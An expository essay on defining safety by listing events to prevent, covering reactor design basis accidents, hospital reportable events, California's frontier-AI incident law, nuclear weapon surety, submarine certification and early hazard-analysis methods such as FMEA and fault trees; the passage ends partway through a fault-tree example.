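# Defining safety by listing the events to prevent

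## What it means to define safety as a list of events

In several high-hazard industries, people define safety by writing down the specific events that must not happen. Nuclear regulators and hospital organisations keep such lists, and since 2025 so has the State of California, for the most powerful AI models. By this definition, a plant or a hospital is safe to the extent that its staff prevent the listed events or keep them from hurting anyone.

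One entry on the American list for reactors is the loss-of-coolant accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* define it as a pipe break that drains a reactor's cooling water faster than the plant can replace it, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) is the current list from the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum, two US organisations that set standards for health care. The first of its 28 entries covers operating on the wrong patient. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

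These entries differ in how closely they are tied to injury. A reactor can lose its coolant without harming anyone if the emergency cooling works. An operation on the wrong patient counts even if the patient is unharmed. The Californian entry applies only after someone has been hurt or has died. Comparing lists therefore requires separate words for the injury, the event and what came before it.

A loss is an outcome that people have decided is unacceptable, such as death, injury or the release of radioactive material. "Decided" is the right word. Ladkin, commenting on the definitions of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, notes that people stipulate what counts as a loss; systems science does not reveal it to them. Agreement on deaths and injuries comes easily, but the choice can run wider. The examples for a vehicle that Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, reproduces from a handbook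 of hazard analysis include a failed mission and dissatisfied customers. An adverse event is narrower: a specific occurrence, with a time and a place, that a safety programme exists to prevent. (In medicine the term also covers any injury that care causes.)

### The car, from both ends

*Design Basis Accidents* (Snell and a co-author, 2009), a chapter of a Canadian course on reactor safety, teaches the rest of the vocabulary using a car as the example. Students imagine that they have just invented the automobile and have to work out what could go wrong.

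An analyst can list the events to prevent by working backwards from the most unwanted one, called the top event. For the inventor of a car, this is the death or injury of an occupant. The analyst first writes down only the immediate causes. The occupant may stop too suddenly when the car hits something heavy, the car may catch fire, or carbon monoxide may collect inside. The analyst then looks for the causes of each of these. The sudden stop can happen in at least two ways. The car may strike an object and the occupant strike the car, or the occupant may fly out and strike the ground. The analyst continues until the causes are basic failures, such as headlights that go out during a drive at night.

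By this point the tree has more branches than anyone could design for, and the analyst has to sort them, using likelihood and possibly consequences. The events that the design must withstand make up the design basis. Collision with another vehicle belongs to it, and seat belts are the provision for it. Driving into a lake does not, and carmakers provide nothing in particular for that case. (Snell and the co-author allow an exception for old Volkswagens, which had a reputation for floating.)

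The other way starts from a part, such as a brake line that leaks. The leak is an initiating event, the first failure or disturbance in a chain that could end in a loss. The car can still stop if the driver pulls the emergency brake and it works. If the emergency brake also fails, the driver can try a low gear. The emergency brake and the low gear are barriers, which are physical, technical or procedural measures that stop the chain before the loss.

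If both fail, the car is moving and the driver cannot stop it. That is a hazard, a state of a system that can lead to a loss if other conditions hold. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a state that leads to an accident when combined with some worst-case state of the surroundings. On an empty, level road, the car rolls to a halt and nobody is hurt. If a lorry is standing ahead, the car hits it. The collision is the adverse event, and the driver's injury is the loss.

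The analyst follows every such chain until the combination of failures is so rare that it falls outside the design basis. For example, an ordinary car has dual hydraulic cylinders and a hand brake with its own mechanical linkage, but no backup for the steering, because brakes fail more often than steering does.

Both searches carry over to a reactor, except that Snell and the co-author suggest "unwanted movement of radioactive materials" as the top event, which comes one step before anyone is injured. The analyst asks where the material is (mostly in the fuel, the coolant, the moderator that slows the neutrons, and the pool for spent fuel) and how it could get from there into air or water. Fuel can release it by overheating, which happens if the coolant cannot shed its heat, the flow is blocked, the power rises out of control, or the coolant is gone. The loss-of-coolant accident is therefore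 one of several causes partway down the tree.

| Term | In the car | In a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A brake line leaks | A coolant pipe breaks |
| Hazard | The car is moving and cannot stop | The fuel makes more heat than the coolant removes |
| Adverse event | A collision | A loss-of-coolant accident |
| Top event | Death or injury of an occupant | Unwanted movement of radioactive material |
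| Loss | Death or injury of an occupant | Radiation injures people |
| Barrier | Emergency brake, low gear, seat belt | Emergency cooling, containment building |

The order of the rows is not fixed. In the reactor, the coolant escapes before the fuel overheats, so the adverse event comes before the hazard. Many analysts would call the loss of coolant the initiating event. The labels depend on where an analyst begins and on what the programme aims to prevent.

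Guarding against an event also takes several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. According to Snell and a co-author, an engineer who installs emergency cooling in case a pipe breaks has done only part of the job. Good pipes and leak detection should make the break less likely, valves that return escaping water to the system can stop a small leak from getting worse, and a containment building must be there in case the emergency cooling fails.

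### What an organisation does with a list

Designers use a list to find out what they must provide for. Under the US reactor rule, they must calculate how emergency cooling would perform after coolant losses of many sizes and locations, and show, among other things, that the metal cladding around the fuel stays at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). They must do this even if they think the accident is far-fetched. Snell and the co-author paraphrase the regulator's attitude as being that designers must provide protection whether or not they think the accident is likely, and must use the assumptions they are given. A general instruction to keep the reactor cool would not specify which accidents to consider, which assumptions to use or what temperature limit to meet.

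A list also settles what counts as an incident. For most entries on the hospital list, a reviewer asks whether the event is clearly tied to a patient's encounter with the health system, whether it did serious harm, and whether staff could largely have prevented it. For nine of the 28, including wrong-patient surgery, the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum don't require serious harm, reasoning that such an event points to a weakness in the hospital's systems even when the patient escapes serious harm. The list has exclusions too, so a surgeon's mark on the wrong knee does not count as wrong-site surgery if nobody has operated yet.

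Agreeing on a list of events makes it possible to count them. The hospital list began in 2002 as the possible basis for a national system of state reporting, and more than 30 states and the District of Columbia now have laws or policies on reporting its events. But the figures are harder to compare because many states and health systems changed the definitions when they adopted them, which the two organisations name as a significant barrier to following the events nationally or over time. The list also leaves out other adverse events that hospitals could usefully report and learn from, as the National Quality Forum acknowledged in an earlier edition, *Serious Reportable Events In Healthcare* (2011). A falling total shows that the listed events have become rarer or that staff report fewer of them, but it doesn't show whether unlisted events have changed.

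The fourth use is to assign responsibility, and practice varies. California requires the developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In hospitals, the duty to report is deliberately separate from blame. The National Quality Forum wrote that listing an event is not an advance judgment that anyone failed to take due care.

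In nuclear power, people disagree about who should be responsible for the list. Many define design basis accidents as those that the regulator requires a designer to analyse. Snell and the co-author object that this moves responsibility for having a reasonable list from the designer, where they think it belongs, to the regulator. They ask whether the person directly responsible for your safety on an aeroplane should be the pilot, the aircraft's designers, or the officials who write the rules. For a long time, Canada's regulator issued long lists of accidents and also required designers to search for any it had missed.

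### A list or a total

Safety can also be defined quite differently, as a tolerable level of risk, without forbidding any particular event. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a committee of the National Academies (2025) says that every system carries some risk, which depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and that a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. The committee calls it a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. It gives the example of jet airliners, which had 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

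In its simplest form the total is a sum over all the events that could do harm,

$$R = \sum_i f_i s_i$$

where $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens in a year and $s_i$ is how many people it kills. Take a plant with two possible accidents. One happens once in 100 years and kills one person; the other happens once in 10,000 years and kills 100. Each adds 0.01 deaths a year to the total. On this definition an engineer may halve whichever is cheaper to halve. If the large accident is on a list of events that the plant must withstand, the engineer has no such freedom, and work on the small one earns no credit against it.

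The complete break of a reactor's largest pipe is a real case where the two definitions lead to different decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in *Draft Rule Conceptual Basis and Draft Rule Language for Proposed Rulemaking* that years of engineering and risk studies had found such a break very unlikely. Someone minimising total risk might well spend the money elsewhere, but the regulation still included the break in July 2026.

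Engineers deal with some events by arguing that they are very unlikely, rather than by using a provision or a sum. If the steel pressure vessel around a reactor core burst suddenly, it would almost immediately destroy every barrier that holds the radioactivity in. One Russian design for a district-heating reactor put a second vessel around the first, but this costs far too much for a large power station. Designers instead follow strict rules for making and inspecting the vessel and argue that it will fail less than once in a million years. Some analyses give a figure of once in a hundred million years. Snell and the co-author advise scepticism about any such figure, since nobody can derive it from experience, and would say only that the frequency is "low enough".

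So whether an event belongs on the list often depends on an estimate of its frequency. Adding up the risks also depends on having a list, because people have to know which events to include. The National Academies committee treats the exhaustive identification of potential harms as central to safety engineering, followed by assessment of their severity and probability. An event that nobody has thought of is missing from the list and adds nothing to the total risk, and it is hard to see how either definition could do better. Snell and a co-author say that no method of identifying accidents beforehand is guaranteed to be complete, and point to the *Titanic* and the *Hindenburg*. They advise searching with more than one technique.

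### What an entry needs

A list entry can guide action only if people can tell whether the event happened, when it happened and what caused it, and if somebody can prevent it. For example, the 2011 edition of the hospital list defines an event as "a discrete, auditable, and clearly defined occurrence" and requires each entry to be unambiguous, serious and largely preventable, with a risk that the hospital's own policies significantly influence.

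Whether a listed event has happened can depend on the meaning of one undefined phrase. The Californian Act defines "deploy", "model weight" and even "property", but not "loss of control". A developer must therefore decide what the phrase means before deciding whether to report.

Whether something counts as an event can depend on its timing. The hospital list includes an object that a surgeon unintentionally leaves inside a patient, but only if it is still there when surgery ends. The 2011 edition therefore also defines the end of surgery as the point when staff have closed every incision, removed the instruments, finished the final count and taken the patient out of the room. A sponge that a nurse misses in the count is an event if it shows up on an X-ray that evening, but not if the surgeon retrieves it while the patient is still on the table.

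Pressure ulcers, the wounds that form when a patient lies too long in one position, are harder to define as events because they develop gradually, and no one can name the minute when an ulcer became serious. The 2011 editors therefore set two criteria. The ulcer must have reached at least the third of four stages of depth, or be too obscured to stage, and the patient must have acquired it after admission. The second criterion can be applied only if someone examined the patient's skin on arrival. For outpatient surgery, the editors conceded that the event would be difficult to discern.

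The cause of a harm is rarely certain on the day it happens. Many hospital entries therefore describe harm as "associated with" a fall or a medication error. In the 2011 glossary, this phrase means that it is reasonable to assume the connection at first and leave a later investigation to confirm or refute it. A design list avoids this difficulty because the engineer chooses the cause in advance, such as a break of a given size in a particular pipe.

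An entry differs from a statement of loss mainly because it names something people can prevent. The handbook that Eclipse reproduces warns against naming components or causes when writing down losses, and rightly, since a death is equally unacceptable whatever led to it. But a car designer needs something more specific to work on than "no deaths on the road", such as "the brake line leaks". What people can prevent also changes over time. In the 2026 edition, "largely preventable" means likely avoidable by means available now, within accepted standards of care, so a new technique can make an injury that doctors once regarded as bad luck eligible for the list.

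## The first lists of accidents that must not happen, 1947 to 1968

Most industries have learned which events to prevent from accidents that happened, but the people who reviewed the first American reactors had almost no accidents to learn from. In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that owned and ran the country's reactors, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker (1997), recounts that Teller ruled out trial and error and said "the trials had to be on paper." He reasoned that a mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people and one in an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150, but one that released a reactor's radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

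### Trials on paper

The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that guaranteed it could not happen. Members then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse. If they found one, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. The only check on completeness was therefore the imagination of a few experts. The committee's first engineer told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

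The committee also wanted an estimate of how probable an accident was. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), it noted in 1950 that other technologies routinely assessed risk by probability. The committee was worried about a violent power surge at the Hanford reactors in Washington State, and a demonstration that the chance of disaster was one in a million would have resolved that concern. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to estimate the probability but had too little operating experience and computing power.

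By 1951 the AEC required designers to set out their reasoning in a hazards summary report, usually before it decided whether to build on a given site. Designers had to list every known hazardous feature of the reactor, give the calculations and assumptions behind each judgment, and estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and what damage would follow. The report also covered where liquids would drain after a major accident, what earthquakes of various intensities would do, how the weather would carry a release, and which people and vital industries lay within range.

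The first civilian reactor, at North Carolina State College, went through this process before it started up in September 1953. NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* lists the hazards the committee asked about: a runaway chain reaction, a large release of radioactive material after a fire, sabotage or an earthquake, and leaks or accidental exposures during routine operation. The college chose a type of reactor whose chain reaction weakens as it heats up, which greatly limited the chance of a runaway, and surrounded it with very dense concrete, partly to discourage saboteurs. The AEC did not deliver fuel until the college had resolved every safety question.

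### From one accident to a set

Reviewers came to call the worst plausible accident the maximum credible accident. Parillo (2019), in *Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, defines it as an accident that would expose the surrounding public to at least as much radiation as any other that seems credible during the plant's lifetime.

The committee first used such an accident to decide how far a reactor should stand from other people. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb, which assumed that half of the fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) escaped from a reactor with no containment building. At the boundary a person would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. For a reactor with a heat output of $P$ kilowatts, the distance in miles was

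$$R = 0.01\sqrt{P}$$

A 10-megawatt reactor needed one mile of land on every side. A station generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which meant producing roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, needed about 17 miles on every side, or about 900 square miles in total.

In the early 1950s General Electric enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel containment shell, and almost every American power reactor designed afterwards had something similar. Applicants therefore changed the accident they assumed. They now supposed that much of the core melted, that the containment held, and that the public was exposed only to the radioactive material that leaked out at the rate the designers had specified.

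Even with a containment, the calculated doses could be very high. The company behind a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota, calculated in 1958 that a person who stayed at the boundary for eight hours, in the path of the release, would receive 4,800 rem (an older unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid. Clifford Beck of the AEC's staff said that autumn that anything over 200 rem would concern him. The committee, by then the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also thought 4,800 rem far too high to accept as a standard, but it recommended the site on condition that the containment met its specified leakage rate and the exclusion area was enlarged. When the committee later reviewed its criteria, Mazuzan reports, one member pointed out that it had always assumed a maximum credible accident and had never discussed how probable one was.

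Applicants also disagreed about what was credible. An AEC report of May 1959, which Parillo quotes, found wide variation in the accidents they assumed and the doses they calculated. It attributed this partly to differences between plants but more to differences in engineering judgment. The AEC's siting rule of 1962 narrowed the range by prescribing how much core damage to assume. It also set limits of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid for a person at the boundary for two hours.

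When the AEC published the rule, it admitted that accidents worse than the supposed maximum were conceivable, though highly improbable. It therefore also required reactors to be some distance from large towns. In the 1961 draft, the AEC had written more bluntly that if an accident beyond the credible ones occurred, the number of people killed "should not be catastrophic". Several commenters objected to that wording, and the AEC left it out of the final rule.

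Considering a single worst accident helped reviewers decide where to build a reactor, but it was less help to an engineer choosing a pump, because an accident that strains one barrier may hardly affect another. A power surge tests the equipment that shuts the reactor down, while a broken pipe tests the emergency cooling, which is needed because fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an account of this period, explains that attention moved from surges to broken pipes because commercial designs limited how fast the power could rise, whereas early calculations suggested that a large break could put the fuel at risk of melting even after a successful shutdown. Loss of coolant then began to dominate the meetings of the AEC and its advisory committee.

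*Design Basis Accidents* also includes earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods in a full set of design basis accidents, because any of them can disable several systems at once, along with operator error and sabotage. The entries serve more to test particular barriers than to predict accidents. To test the containment of an American reactor, for example, engineers have had to assume that a prescribed fraction of the core's radioactive material escapes into the building, even though the emergency cooling is meant to prevent this.

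General Electric objected in the late 1960s that the AEC's chosen events overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. Lists built from worst cases do have this weakness, because a plant's equipment may cope with the largest break while its operators have no good plan for a small leak.

### WASH-740 and the missing probability

Congress had meanwhile asked how much damage a reactor accident could do. Electricity companies were unwilling to carry liability beyond what private insurers would cover, and legislators were considering a bill to have the government pay claims above that amount. Brookhaven National Laboratory supplied an estimate in March 1957, in a report known by its document number, WASH-740.

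Brookhaven's researchers imagined an accident at a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts, about 30 miles from a major city. They assumed the reactor had run for 180 days, so its fuel held close to its full load of fission products, and they varied how much escaped. If all the fission products left the core but the containment held, they expected no injuries under the best conditions. If volatile products and 1% of the strontium reached the air, they estimated between 2 and 900 deaths. If half of all the fission products reached the air, they estimated 0 to 3,400 deaths, 0 to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage.

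The famous figures of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage are the top of a range, which is wide because the researchers tried four kinds of weather and two sizes of particle. They declined to call the figures an upper limit because certain weather, combined with other very adverse conditions, could do more damage.

They could say much less about how likely any of this was, and Mazuzan describes three ways they considered of estimating it. One was operating experience. Reactors had run since 1942 with a remarkable safety record, but for far too few years to show how likely an accident was. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, one needs about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 3,000 years of running 100 reactors. The reactors would also have to stay the same, and the researchers warned that designs were still changing. They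 added that old plants might develop unforeseen faults and that a clean record might make people complacent.

Another method was to give a value to each factor that could cause or prevent an accident, then combine the values. Several factors were favourable, such as the tendency of most reactors to lose power as they heat up, the pressure vessel and the containment. But nobody knew how years of radiation would change the metals inside a reactor, or under exactly what conditions uranium and zirconium would react explosively with water, so the researchers could not calculate a dependable total.

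The only remaining option was to ask experts. Some thought that such a figure was impossible to compute, and others feared that stating one would suggest more confidence than they had. A few were willing to guess, and they put each reactor's yearly chance of major core damage with no release from the reactor vessel at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Their guesses for a major release outside the containment ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The report said that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

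It used them all the same, in a calculation that its authors called highly speculative. Taking the most pessimistic guess for the worst accident, 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident,

$$100 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 3{,}000 = 3 \text{ deaths a year}$$

Averaged over the American population of the time, this comes to about one chance in 50 million per person per year, compared with one in 5,000 for death in a car accident. The most optimistic guess would make the risk another 10,000 times smaller, so the comparison with cars depended almost entirely on which expert's guess was used.

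A second attempt went no better. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, and Brookhaven found that an accident would have worse consequences because reactors had grown. According to Wellock, the AEC then obtained two estimates of the probability of a major accident. One firm, working from limited operating data, concluded that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year among 1,000 reactors. The other estimate combined judgment with failure data and put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion. The AEC's regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

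*Design Basis Accidents* criticises WASH-740 from the opposite side, calling it misleading about the danger. The paper notes that a backyard swimming pool holds enough water to drown hundreds of people, but there is no credible way to deliver the right amount to each of them. It adds that even the Chernobyl disaster caused no prompt deaths off the site. This is a strong objection to quoting the 3,400 deaths as a forecast. But whether a mechanism is credible depends on its likelihood, which the WASH-740 researchers had said plainly they could not estimate. Reviewers had to rely on lists based on judgment until the AEC made a more serious attempt to estimate probabilities in the 1970s.

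### The Canadian targets

Canadian engineers decided how often a disaster could be allowed to happen, rather than estimating how often one would happen, and then worked out what each system would have to achieve to meet that limit.

Ernest Siddall of the Chalk River laboratories began in 1959 with coal, which was Ontario's alternative. He wanted nuclear power to be five times safer, and derived a target of 0.2 deaths a year for a remote power station. He took his disaster from WASH-740. For it to happen, the cooling or the control of power had to fail, the shutdown system had to fail as well, and the containment had to be absent or ineffective. Siddall allowed one loss of coolant in 50 years and one failure of the shutdown system in 500 demands. In an example by the authors of *Design Basis Accidents*, these combine as

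$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{500} = \frac{1}{25{,}000} \text{ per year}$$

He allowed for loss of power control from once in 16 years to once in 160, depending on severity. The same multiplication gives once in 8,000 to once in 80,000 years.

In 1961 George Laurence, who later headed Canada's nuclear regulator, set a stricter goal of one death per hundred years. He estimated that a disaster at a remote plant would cause fewer than 1,000 early deaths. Dividing 0.01 deaths a year by 1,000 deaths gives a permitted frequency of one disaster in 100,000 years. Laurence allocated this frequency among three failures that would all have to coincide to cause a disaster.

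| | Siddall, 1959 | Laurence, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.2 deaths a year | 0.01 deaths a year |
| First failure | Loss of coolant, once in 50 years | Any normal operating system, once in 10 years |
| Protection fails | Shutdown, 1 in 500 demands | Shutdown or emergency cooling, 1 in 100 demands |
| Containment fails | Not in the example | 1 in 100 demands |
| Combined frequency | Once in 25,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |

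Laurence chose figures as loose as one failure in 10 years because people could check them, although no electricity company would accept a plant that lost its coolant that often. No one can run a reactor for 100,000 years to measure its accident rate, but operators can test a shutdown system 300 times. If it works every time, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 demands, and if it is less reliable than required, they find out early. This was a considerable improvement on asking experts to estimate the overall accident rate by feel.

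The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Written out in full, the frequency of a disaster is

$$f \times P(\text{protection fails} \mid \text{first failure}) \times P(\text{containment fails} \mid \text{both})$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the first failure and each bar means "given that". An operator who tests the shutdown system on a quiet afternoon measures how often it fails on quiet afternoons. That figure can stand in the formula only if the first failure doesn't make the protection any more likely to fail.

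Suppose that 1 in 20 of Laurence's first failures is a loss of electrical power that also disables the protection and the containment. At one first failure every 10 years, these power losses alone would cause a disaster about once in 200 years. Every system could still pass its separate tests, but the combined figure would be wrong by a factor of about 500.

Canadian designers therefore kept the safety systems physically and logically separate from the equipment that ran the plant, but until the mid-1980s they had no good systematic way to verify the separation. Analysts who later examined the Douglas Point reactor of the 1960s found excellent separation between control and shutdown, but also some shared dependence on electrical power and water supplies.

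Much of this concern with shutdown stems from an accident on 12 December 1952, when the core of NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River, was damaged partly because its complicated shutdown system did not work properly. Hydraulic pressure drove the shutdown rods, and dirt could impair them. Later Canadian power reactors (the CANDU type) had shutdown systems unlike NRX's, but their designers still had to analyse every accident on the assumption that one shutdown system failed completely, however rare that combination might be.

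A designer could argue that even the worst accident with a failed shutdown system would not release enough energy to break the containment, but the analysis was speculative. The designers eventually added a second, fully independent shutdown system. In 1972 the Canadian regulator confirmed that a plant with two capable, independent systems did not have to assume the loss of both. American reactors generally have one shutdown system, and their list of accidents includes its failure only after fairly frequent disturbances. The difference comes more from history than from calculation, though the Canadian rule did lead to a second shutdown system that calculation alone might not have justified.

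By 1967 Canada's regulator had reduced the range of possible accidents to two classes: single failures, in which any one operating system failed, and dual failures, in which a safety system was also out of action. In their final form, the rules allowed a single failure once in 3 years and a dual failure once in 3,000 years, with a dose limit for each. Designers could use the scheme easily, but it did not cover a single cause, such as a loss of instrument air, that made several operating systems fail together, even if this was more likely than the listed combinations.

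### Nuclear weapons

The US Defense Department's surety standards for nuclear weapons are much shorter than a reactor's list. ("Surety" covers safety, security and control.) The department words them as four duties to take "positive measures". Stated as events to prevent, they are:

- a weapon produces a nuclear yield after an accident, or after a crew jettisons it;
- someone deliberately arms, launches, fires or releases a weapon without proper authority;
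- a weapon arms, launches, fires or releases inadvertently;
- someone gains access to a weapon because its security is inadequate.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, added numerical limits for accidental detonation. In normal conditions, the chance that faulty components would set off a weapon was not to exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, the limit was one in a million per accident. Walske also limited the risk from the conventional explosive that surrounds and compresses a warhead's plutonium. If that explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT was not to exceed one in a million.

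Two crashes had recently shown what such accidents look like. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. Four hydrogen bombs fell from the B-52. The conventional explosive in two of them detonated on impact and scattered plutonium over the countryside. A third landed largely intact, and the US Navy spent about 80 days finding the fourth in the sea. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosive in all four of its bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the area.

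No nuclear explosion followed in either case, so the first accident on the list had not occurred. That is encouraging, but six bombs are a very small sample. If each bomb is treated as a separate trial, six without a nuclear yield rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance above about 39% per bomb. Evidence for a chance as low as one in a million had to come from experiments and calculations on the design.

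Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, but both did serious harm that the four standards don't mention. At Palomares the Americans removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and at Thule they shipped contaminated ice and snow to the United States.

Walske's limits applied to nuclear yield and set no figure for the scattering of plutonium. A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell addressed this gap in its December 1990 report to the House Armed Services Committee, treating scattering as a separate hazard that had received less attention than detonation. Much less has to go wrong for plutonium to scatter than for a nuclear detonation to occur. If a fire or impact sets off the conventional explosive, or a fire melts through the metal shell around the plutonium, people downwind may breathe in fine particles.

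The two events call for partly different barriers. Electrical devices that keep stray current from the detonators help prevent a nuclear explosion, but they won't stop a crash from setting off the explosive directly. The panel therefore favoured insensitive high explosive, which is far harder to set off by impact or fire, and fire-resistant shells around the plutonium. It was particularly worried about the warheads on the Trident II missile, which contained ordinary high explosive and sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate in a handling accident.

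### Submarines

The US Navy drew up its list after a disaster. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England with 129 men aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and let in seawater. The water probably disrupted electrical equipment and the reactor shut down, which left the submarine without its main propulsion. The crew then failed to expel enough water from the ballast tanks to rise, probably because moisture froze in the compressed-air pipes. (Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustics analyst, later argued from sound recordings that an electrical failure came first and that the submarine did not flood until its hull collapsed.)

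Within months the Navy had started a programme called SUBSAFE to keep water out of its submarines and, if water does get in, to ensure that the crew can regain control and reach the surface. Engineers identify the hull, pipes, valves and controls needed to do this. The Navy won't certify a submarine without "objective quality evidence" for each of them, meaning verifiable records of the materials, workmanship and tests. Auditors check both the shipyards and the submarines.

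The programme deliberately leaves out nearly everything else. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House committee in October 2003 that other programmes dealt with fire, weapons and the reactor, and that SUBSAFE did not cover whether a submarine completed its mission. The narrow scope makes it possible to demand evidence for each joint and valve, but it also means that a SUBSAFE certificate does not guarantee against a fire or a torpedo explosion.

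Sullivan told the committee that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the 40 years since, it had lost one, when the earlier rate would have meant about 13. That submarine, the *Scorpion*, sank in May 1968 with 99 men and had no SUBSAFE certification. The Navy had never lost a submarine that was certified.

The old rate is a poor guide, however, because many of those 16 were small, early boats. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines. The *Cochino* sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fire, the *Stickleback* in 1958 after a collision, and the *Thresher* in 1963. Only the *Thresher* clearly fits the events that SUBSAFE addresses. At a rate of one such loss in about 18 years, we would expect 2.2 in the next 40, with about an 11% chance of none. Even this rate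 probably overstates the earlier danger, since the period ends with the accident that prompted the programme. The record after 1963 is consistent with SUBSAFE having worked, but better designs, training and operating limits could also account for part of it.

The *San Francisco*, a certified submarine, provides more direct evidence. In January 2005 it struck an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor, injured many more and wrecked the bow, but the inner hull held, and the crew blew the ballast tanks and surfaced.

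## Systematic searches for hazards, 1960s to 1980s

Teller's committee could consider an accident only if one of its members thought of it. Over the following decades, engineers in several industries came to rely less on inspiration by dividing a system into small pieces and asking the same questions about each one. Experts still had to answer the questions, but they now worked through the system in a fixed order and left a written record of what they had considered.

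Four methods became standard, and they differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

| Method | Starting point | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis | Each part | How can it fail, and what happens then? | A worksheet of failures and their effects |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | What could cause it? | Combinations of failures, with probabilities |
| Hazard and operability study | Each pipe or process step | What if the flow, temperature or pressure is not as intended? | A worksheet of deviations and actions |
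| Functional hazard assessment | Each thing an aircraft must do | What if it can't do this, or does it at the wrong time? | Failure conditions, each with a severity class and a probability limit |

### Failure modes and effects analysis

The US military had a written procedure for failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) by 1949. The analyst lists the parts of a system, writes down every way each part can fail (its failure modes), and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. For example, a household water heater has a burner that heats the tank, a thermostat that turns the burner off when the water is hot enough, and a relief valve that lets water out if the pressure gets too high.

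| Part | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Leaves the burner on | Water overheats until the relief valve opens |
| Thermostat | Leaves the burner off | No hot water |
| Relief valve | Leaks | Hot water drips onto the floor |
| Relief valve | Sticks shut | None in normal use |

The worst accident, a burst tank, is missing from the worksheet because it takes two failures, a thermostat that leaves the burner on and a relief valve that sticks shut. An analyst who considers them one at a time will find each tolerable. *Design Basis Accidents* makes the same criticism of FMEA, that it tends to stop after the first failure.

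The table for a large system can have thousands of rows, so analysts often rank the failures by a "risk priority number". They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call multiplying the scores mathematically flawed, because each scale only puts failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

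The flaw can change which failure a team fixes first. Suppose that a frequent nuisance scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection, which multiply to 192. A rarer but much more serious failure that scores 8, 3 and 8 also gets 192. If the team raises both severities by one point, the nuisance rises to 256 and the serious failure only to 216.

### Fault trees

An analyst who wants to find combinations of failures can start from the accident instead. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, did this in 1962 when it studied the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile, starting from an accidental launch. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson, working with A. Mearns, with the technique, called the fault tree. Boeing then applied it to the whole missile system and later to aircraft. According to Wellock, Bell explained the method in 1963 with a simplified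 tree for a household water heater.

The analyst works backwards from the top event, as in the car example, but joins the causes with logic gates. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that causes meet at an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and at an AND gate if all of them must happen together. The analyst stops at basic failures for which data exist.

Here is a small tree for the heater, with invented probabilities for one year. It includes mineral scale from hard water, which can coat the thermostat's sensor and clog the relief valve. This cause is easy to overlook on a worksheet that lists each part separately.

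- **The tank bursts** (AND)
  - The burner keeps heating (OR)
    - The thermostat fails, $T = 0.01$
    - Scale disables both devices, $S = 0.001$
  - The relief valve doesn't open (OR)
    - The valve sticks, $V = 0.01$
    - Scale disables both devices, $S = 0.001$

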